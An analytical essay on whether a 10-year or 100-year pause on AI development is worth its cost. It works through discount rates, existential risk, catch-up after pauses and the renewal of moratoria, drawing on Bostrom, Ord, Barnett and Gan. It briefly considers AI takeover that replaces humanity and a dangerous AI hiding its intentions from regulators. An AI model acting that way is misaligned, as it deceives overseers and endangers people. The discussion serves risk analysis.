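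These numbers seem to make speed urgent, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more. A delay loses some years of a settled universe, while an existential catastrophe loses all of them. If that future would last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. Bostrom accordingly values a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for the cost of never settling space, as an online reference entry, *Astronomical waste*, points out. Bostrom meant the cost of settling it late.)

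If every year of a billion-year future is equally valuable, as assumed in the table, a 10-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future's value and a 100-year delay loses one part in 10 million. Either delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of long-run survival by proportionally more than it reduces the future's value.

| Length of the future | Lost to a 10-year delay | Lost to a 100-year delay | Rise in the chance of survival that justifies the extra 90 years |
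|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.000009% |

The last column is a proportion, so a rise of 10% means, for example, from 50% to 55%.

Toby Ord explains the pattern in a book chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The amount lost to a delay doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, but the value of preventing a catastrophe grows in proportion to the future's length.

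Ord suggests that the value of each year might grow with the cube of time as people spread through space. The share lost to each delay would then be four times as large as if every year were equally valuable, but still very small. Exponential growth would make the losses much larger. If the value of each year rose by 1% a year until the end, a 10-year delay would lose 9.5% of the total and a 100-year delay 63%, however long the future lasted. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for so long, given physical limits.

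Without discounting, the background hazard during a delay reduces the value of the future much more than the lost time does. Each year of delay uses up a billionth of a billion-year future. A hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the chance of survival by a thousandth over the same year, which is a million times as much. Even the risk from natural disasters alone, at its upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, would matter about a thousand times as much as the lost time. With a zero discount rate, the better delay is therefore the one that gives the better chance of survival, which is not always the longer one.

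### Does a delay also postpone the end?

The calculation so far assumes that humanity's end date is fixed. Ord argues in his 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings the end closer. The same analysis applies to delays, with the signs reversed.

If the end date is fixed, for example because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits the Earth, a delay of T years adds T years at today's level of value, v₀, and removes T years at the final level, v₁, so the loss is (v₁ − v₀)T.

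The timing of humanity's end might instead depend on the pace of progress. Ord's example is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Faster progress could also bring forward a nuclear war or the exhaustion of natural resources. In these cases a delay postpones the end as well as the benefits, so it adds v₀T and removes nothing. Ord compares faster progress to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving, so a delay would be like playing that song twice.

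Suppose a year at the end is worth ten times as much as a year today. The table shows the effect of each delay, measured in years of life at today's level.

| Humanity's end date | 10-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −90 | −900 |
| Moves with progress | +10 | +100 |
| Equal chance of each | −40 | −400 |

If the end moves with progress, the 100-year delay is better than the 10-year delay even though waiting has done nothing for safety.

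If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, a delay changes the value of the future by (v₀ − qv₁)T. In this example, a delay does harm if q is above 10%. Ord thinks this could be a promising way to defend faster progress, because the final years might be far better than the present. If they were a million times as good, a delay would do harm if q were above one in a million.

Ord's formulas are approximations for small shifts, and they assume life stays the same during the delay. Allowing for ordinary growth makes little difference. With consumption growing by 2% a year, Jones's value of life and a σ of 2, the added century is worth about 109 years at today's level instead of 100.

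A more serious difficulty is that Ord, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, treats all kinds of progress as moving together. A pause on AI alone could either postpone the end or bring it closer. Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and suggests that people may need to favour some kinds over others.

### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

Disagreement about ρ doesn't always affect the result. In Jones's first model of how long to run a risky AI, ρ and population size cancel out. Jones explains that they multiply the value of the extra growth and the value of the lives at risk by the same factor.

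Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, a 2024 essay, generalises this result. Suppose a technology has a probability s of not causing immediate extinction, and if it succeeds it makes life k times as good at every later date. If the future is worth V without the technology, it is worth skV with it. The technology is therefore worth the risk if

s > 1/k.

V cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on the discount rate, the future population, or later extinction risks that the technology leaves unchanged. A technology that made life twice as good would justify a 50% risk of extinction, and one that made it ten times as good would justify a 90% risk. Ord finds the 90% figure "a little disconcerting" and adds that slower, more careful development might bring the same benefits with less risk.

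The cancellation works only if the benefit raises welfare by the same factor at all times. It doesn't work in Jones's second model, where the benefits of faster growth build up gradually. Ord acknowledges that it also doesn't work for trading years of delay against risk.

Still, Ord's set-up makes some comparisons between the two delays independent of ρ. If life without the technology stays at today's level, launching after T years instead of never adds

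(sk − 1) × e^(−ρT)/ρ

years of life at today's level. A positive ρ changes the size of this number but not whether it is above or below zero. Suppose a successful launch makes life twice as good, and the launch risk after 100 years is 1%. If the risk after 10 years is also 1%, the 10-year delay is better at every positive ρ. If it is above 50%, the early launch is worse than no launch, so the 100-year delay is better at every ρ. The discount rate matters only between these cases. With a 20% risk after 10 years, for example, the longer delay is better if ρ is below about 0.55%.

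### Objections to the long-term argument

Besides a zero discount rate, Bostrom's argument assumes that value grows in proportion to population, so that a billion happy lives are worth a billion times as much as one. Bostrom says it is enough for a significant part of value to grow this way. The argument also assumes that new people fully replace those who die during the wait, which is false on the person-affecting view.

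Another assumption is that civilisation will be just as good if it expands later. This is doubtful for a delay of 10 million years, more than thirty times as long as our species has existed. It is more plausible for a delay of 100 years, but even a tiny difference would matter. If the wait changed people's values enough to make a billion-year future worse by one part in 10 million, the harm would equal the loss from the delay itself.

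#### Can anyone predict effects over a billion years?

Barnett argues that nobody can predict how today's choices will affect the far future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over even 20 or 30 years. Few people would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Barnett therefore gives most weight to the effects on people alive today.

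This objection applies however many lives are at stake. If a delay is as likely to harm the far future as to help it, its expected effect is zero. A defender of delay needs a reason to expect a lasting effect in one direction.

Extinction may provide that reason, because it could happen soon and nobody could reverse it. Guthmann also replied to Barnett that some very long-run outcomes are easier to foresee than others. Someone who saw the first humans might have guessed that they would come to dominate chimpanzees, without being able to predict much else. Guthmann added that Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unknowable while taking its medical benefits for granted.

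Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, suggested that the amount of change limits prediction, rather than the number of years. If growth became ten times as fast, people might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. On this view, a growth explosion would make the future harder to predict no matter when it began.

#### Would AI successors fill the gap?

Barnett's main objection is that an asteroid could leave the Earth almost lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive, build their own civilisation and settle space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the rest of the future would not be empty.

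A commenter named Denkenberger replied that this works only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as a human one. Let f be the value of the AI future as a share of the human one. In a billion-year future, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of

0.01 × (1 − f) × 1,000,000,000 years.

If f is 90%, that is a million years. It falls to 100 years only if f is 99.999%.

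This reply is less decisive than it looks, because the argument depends on the expected value of f. Someone who thinks an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one should expect an f of 1. Preventing a takeover would then add nothing to the expected value of the far future, even though the two futures would certainly differ in value.

Barnett sees no good reason to expect f to be below 1. In a February 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued that utilitarians should not favour humans over conscious AIs. AI populations could also be enormous, which many utilitarians would count as a reason to speed AI up. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett considers three moral perspectives and finds that only one, which is not standard total utilitarianism, clearly supports a significant delay.

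Critics have given several reasons to expect a lower f. One commenter, replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that the kinds of beings a civilisation creates might matter much more than their number. The commenter also expected people who reflect on their values to reach conclusions closer to the commenter's own, and noted that some of the richest people already give much of their wealth to what they consider altruism.

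Others questioned whether there would be a civilisation at all. One commenter thought AI minds might have only brief bursts of experience, with no lasting goals. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that someone could misuse AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could survive without people. The AI systems would then stop running once the power stations failed.

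Tremlett's case is the clearest, because a catastrophe that leaves no successors is as bad for the far future as an asteroid strike. The other arguments are reasons to lower the estimate of f, but they don't establish by how much. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake can set f well below 1 without deciding whether AIs are conscious.

#### Would the effects of delay last?

Barnett also argues that preventing a takeover now might only postpone one. Humans would keep control for longer, but the extra period could be very short compared with a billion years.

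Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually but thought that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it would leave astronomical stakes. The stakes would be astronomical compared with eight billion lives, but that alone doesn't justify a delay, because on Bostrom's figures a delay also loses an astronomical number of lives.

Suppose f is 90% and preventing a takeover has a 1% chance of securing human control for good. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth 10,000 years of delay. If that chance is one in 10,000, the cut is worth 100 years of delay, and if it is one in a billion, about nine hours. These figures leave out the value of keeping control temporarily, but they show that the long-term argument can hold even when a lasting effect is unlikely, though not when its probability is extremely small.

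In the discussion of Barnett's quick takes, Emre Kaplan argued that AI's effects will probably be irreversible and that a delay gives people time to learn. On this view, raising the chance of a utopia rather than a mediocre future by two percentage points matters far more than reaching utopia 10 years sooner. The arithmetic clearly supports this for a billion-year future, as long as the delay raises that chance.

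Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter thought that people then could not have used the extra years to learn anything helpful, but that caution might have been right if they could have.

### What a very small discount rate changes

Bostrom says that some discounting is compatible with the conclusion that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. His exchange rate between delay and risk is much more sensitive to discounting, because at a positive discount rate ρ, an endless future counts for only as much as 1/ρ undiscounted years. The last column of the table shows the longest delay that would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk from 1% to zero.

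| Time preference (ρ) | Weight of an endless future | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.0000001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

A rate of 0.1% therefore shortens the worthwhile delay from 10 million years to 10 years. At that rate, a 100-year delay would have to cut the risk from 9.5% to zero to be worthwhile. Ord also points out that at a ρ of 1%, damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years matters less than one year of the same damage today.

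A small ρ can also make the result almost independent of when humanity ends. Suppose the future lasts a million years, each ten times as good as a year today, and delaying progress postpones the end by the same amount. Without discounting, the 10-year delay adds 10 years of life at today's level and the 100-year delay adds 100. At a ρ of 0.1%, they instead lose about 90 and 856, close to the losses with a fixed end date and no discounting. This is because the years added at the end are discounted to almost nothing, while the good years still start later. Delay becomes harmful once ρ is above roughly 0.00001%. Ord finds it troubling to defend progress this way, because the argument depends on ignoring losses to the last generations.

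A discount rate that represents extinction risk behaves differently, because the risk might fall. A commenter discussing the online essay *The discount rate is not zero* argued that civilisation will probably reach a stable, safe state. Space settlements could survive local disasters, and aligned AI could block many threats. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hazard soon falls to zero and the future lasts a billion years, and a 50% chance that the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever. The expected length of the future is then about 500 million years, almost all of it from the safe case. Weitzman's point about uncertain interest rates applies here too, because the lowest rate dominates the long run. By contrast, with a ρ of 0.1%, a safe future of a billion years counts for only 1,000 years.

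## Checking how long a pause really delays growth

The loss formula depends on how many years growth is delayed, but governments and companies can choose only how long to pause some kinds of AI development.

### Catching up after a pause

During a pause on training new models, manufacturers can keep improving chips, companies can keep building data centres, and researchers can keep looking for better algorithms. As a result, development can go faster after the pause than it did before.

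*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose computing power doubles every six months, even when it isn't developing new models. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

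A lab that stops for a year therefore has four times as much computing power at each later stage. It can repeat its original path exactly a year late by using 12.5% of its computing power for research instead of 50%, which leaves much more for safety research or customers. If it keeps using 50%, it finishes only 5.2 months late.

Gan's equations give the delay for other pauses too. If a pause lasts P years and begins R years before development would otherwise have finished, the finish is late by

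log₂(1 + (2^P − 1)/2^R)

years. The table applies this to three lengths of pause.

| Time left when the pause begins | Delay from a 1-year pause | From a 10-year pause | From a 100-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 years | 9.8 years | 99.8 years |
| 18 months | 0.4 years | 8.5 years | 98.5 years |
| 5 years | 0.04 years | 5.0 years | 95 years |
| 10 years | 0.001 years | 1.0 year | 90 years |

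Development can't finish before the pause ends, so catching up afterward can save at most the time that was left when the pause began. That time could be most of a 10-year pause but only a small part of a 100-year one. If five years were left and catching up saved all five, then at a delay rate (δ) of 3% the 10-year pause would lose 14% of the explosion's value and the 100-year pause 94%. The longer pause would lose 6.7 times as much as the shorter one, compared with 3.7 times as much without catching up.

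The rows for longer pauses overstate the catching up. Computing power would grow a millionfold in a decade if it quadrupled every year, but companies might buy far fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. If computing power and everything else stayed the same during the pause, each delay would equal the length of the pause.

A recent case shows how large the gap can be. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay would last until at least January and was meant to address safety and security concerns. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the length as six weeks or more and says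 that no incident prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly. Anthropic has stopped one training run, but its other research continues. Entering six weeks into the loss formula instead of two to three days would overstate the lost growth by a factor of 14 to 21.

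Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the company's competitive position, but that is different from when the world gets advanced AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, in which case the pause might not delay anything.

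A pause in one country has a similar limit. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. A 10-year pause by the leader alone might therefore delay advanced AI by little more than a year, unless the rival progressed more slowly after catching up. At a δ of 3%, a one-year delay loses 3% of the explosion's value, compared with 26% for a 10-year delay. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, so the safety benefit could also be small or negative.

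### Pausing early or late

The timing of a pause affects both the delay it causes and the safety it provides. In Gan's model, a one-year pause that begins three months before the end delays the finish by 10.6 months, twice as much as a pause at the start, because the lab has less time to catch up.

Gan also finds that a month of pause usually improves safety more if it comes earlier, because early safety research protects every later model and waiting is less dangerous while the current model is weak. In the main scenario, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 15%, if the lab moves its research computing to safety and then repeats its original path. In the last month or two, extra waiting increases the danger.

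Bostrom favours a late pause because researchers can learn most from a finished system. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and the best time to pause is still the start. It moves to the ninth month only if half of the early safety knowledge also stops being useful. Even then, pausing later rather than at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

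The two models disagree mainly about whether a powerful system is dangerous before its release. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developers can study a finished system safely. In Gan's main scenario, half of the danger comes from operating the current model. Gan's percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on measurements, so they illustrate the disagreement but don't settle it.

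Bostrom also makes a political argument for waiting to pause. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. This is a good reason not to use up public patience on a pause that does little for safety, but it doesn't help a government that may not recognise the right moment until it is too late.

### Why the delay can be longer than the pause

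Short pauses can add up because each new model has to wait. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the transition to advanced AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second.

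A temporary pause could cause a much longer delay if it became indefinite. In a 2023 online essay, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could pass an indefinite ban, keep extending a temporary one, or set rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

Germany is Barnett's main example of a pause that was extended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. In the United States, building nuclear plants remained legal, but Barnett notes that capacity has barely changed since 1990 and blames this partly on regulators, who can keep tightening the rules. Bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes have also lasted. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear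 tests led to a treaty in 1963, but the moratorium itself collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Barnett gives three examples of pauses that ended quickly. In 1974, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them. A partial moratorium in 2013 covered genetic screening in the United States, and a 2014 moratorium covered research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

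These cases show that either outcome is possible, but a handful of chosen examples isn't enough to estimate a probability. It is also debatable whether the lasting bans blocked a technology. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant called nuclear energy the classic example of a technology blocked indefinitely. Another replied that the United States still had 94 working reactors and France 57. The first answered that the potential was vastly larger. For economic growth, the relevant comparison is between actual use and potential, because people can lose most of a technology's benefits without any formal ban if they use it far below its potential.

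Barnett has better reasons to expect that an AI pause in particular would be extended. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety might wait for decades. A longer pause could also lead to a larger jump in capability when it ended, which would make governments more reluctant to end it. And people who feared for their jobs could support an extension even if the original safety concerns had faded.

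Another participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that most past bans were regional, so people could see what places without a ban gained. Nobody could make that comparison during a global pause on AI, so voters would see the dangers that prompted the pause but not the growth they were missing.

But a very long pause would be hard to enforce. Barnett argues that any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and that governments haven't even managed to stop tax havens. Training would also get cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision was halving about every nine months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall about 10,000-fold in a decade, even if chips didn't improve. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

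One critic of Bostrom's similar warning replied that the world already controls nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without totalitarian rule, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This reply is reasonable for a 10-year pause if training still needs large data centres, but much weaker for a 100-year pause, because someone might by then be able to train a dangerous system on ordinary computers.

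The difficulty of enforcement also weakens Barnett's claim that an indefinite pause is likely. A 10-year pause may well last longer than planned, and a 100-year pause may well end early, so their actual lengths could differ by much less than 90 years.

### Deciding to wait again and again

Even people who want the pause to end may keep renewing it. Bostrom suggests one possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. If the swimmer had a constant discount rate, that hesitation would imply a rate of about 50% a minute.

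A simple example shows how this could delay AI repeatedly. Suppose a launch has an immediate downside of 10, such as the risk of disaster, and later benefits of 15. People give full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. A launch today is worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5, so they postpone it. A launch in ten years is worth −5 + 7.5, or 2.5, so they sincerely plan to launch then. After ten years, the downside is immediate again, so they postpone the launch again.

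A constant discount rate doesn't cause this reversal, because it shrinks the costs and benefits of the planned launch by the same factor. The calculations in earlier sections use a constant rate, so they assume people keep to their plans.

Bostrom adds that a pause could continue even if everyone were consistent. The people in charge may be fairly young and healthy and prefer to wait for decades. After those decades, a new group with its own reasons to wait may have taken over.

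In Bostrom's basic formula, the pause wouldn't be renewed endlessly if each generation were like the last. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people with 60 years left to live want to launch once the risk reaches 13%. A new generation with the same life expectancy would choose the same threshold and launch on the same date. The pause gets longer only if the new decision-makers are more cautious, for example because they expect to live longer or are more comfortable.

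Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement if several developers could launch. The danger is greater if one developer dominates or an international body controls the launch date. A pause strong enough to hold worldwide for ten years may therefore be the hardest to end.

### The expected cost of renewal

Suppose a pause lasts ten years and has an even chance of being renewed for another ten each time it expires. At a δ of 3%, 74% of the explosion's value remains after ten years, 55% after twenty and 41% after thirty. The chances that the pause ends at those points are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and they keep halving each decade. Weighting each remaining value by its chance gives an expected 59%, so the expected loss is 41%, compared with 26% for a pause that certainly ends after ten years.

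In general, if q is the chance of renewal and x is the share of value that remains after a decade, the expected remaining share is

(1 − q)x/(1 − qx).

| Chance of renewal each decade | Average delay | Expected loss at δ = 1% | Expected loss at δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 13 years | 12% | 32% |
| 50% | 20 years | 17% | 41% |
| 75% | 40 years | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 100 years | 51% | 78% |

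The average delay isn't enough to calculate the expected loss. With a 90% chance of renewal, the average delay is 100 years, but the expected loss at a δ of 3% is 78%, compared with 95% for a certain 100-year delay. The expected loss is lower because many of these pauses end within a few decades, when much of the value remains, while the loss from the few that last for centuries can't exceed 100%.

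At a δ of 3%, a 10-year pause has an expected loss of 41% whether it has a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent or an even chance of renewal each decade. At a δ of 0.1%, the chance of a permanent ban raises the expected loss from 1% to about 21%, while the chance of renewal raises it only to 2%. Someone who cares about the far future should therefore worry much more about a pause that never ends than about one that lasts several decades too long.

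The chance that a pause collapses early further narrows the gap between the two pauses. Suppose each has a 2% chance of collapsing every year, and the 10-year pause also has a 50% chance of being renewed each decade. At a δ of 3%, the expected losses are 34% for the 10-year pause and 60% for the 100-year pause. The expected loss from the longer pause is then only 1.8 times as large, even though the pause is officially ten times as long. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has good data on how long a pause on AI would last.

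### What to specify before comparing pauses

For a useful comparison, we need to know which developers and activities each pause covers, and we need a forecast of when the explosion would otherwise have begun. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The delay would be 10 years if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but only two years if it would arrive in 2038.

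How long a pause lasts also depends on how it expires. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless governments vote to renew it is less likely to continue through inaction than one that lasts until they vote to lift it. Bostrom notes that a pause by a company using up its lead has a natural limit, because it loses its purpose once competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Anthropic's delay has no fixed end. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January.

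A pause that ends based on evidence needs a stated test, and its length is hard to predict. If the test is that launch risk has fallen from 50% to 5%, the pause lasts 22 years when the risk falls by 10% a year and 229 years when it falls by 1% a year. Gan finds that the delay from a cap on monthly risk similarly depends on how productive safety research is. The cap delays development by 12 months if the research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A fixed end date makes the delay easier to predict but leaves the final risk uncertain.

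Bostrom models repeated safety tests as a compromise, in which developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the model, the chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a 20% risk from a 10% risk. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

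Finally, anyone comparing the delays should state what happens to computing power and research during the pause. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows about four times as fast if a lab moves its research computing to safety instead of using it to serve customers. If chip production continues, the lab can catch up afterwards, which shortens the delay but could make the next stage more dangerous. Gan's model assumes each step forward is equally risky at any speed, but Bostrom warns that a sudden advance could be riskier than steady progress. Freezing chip production as well would reduce that danger but bring the delay closer to the full length of the pause.
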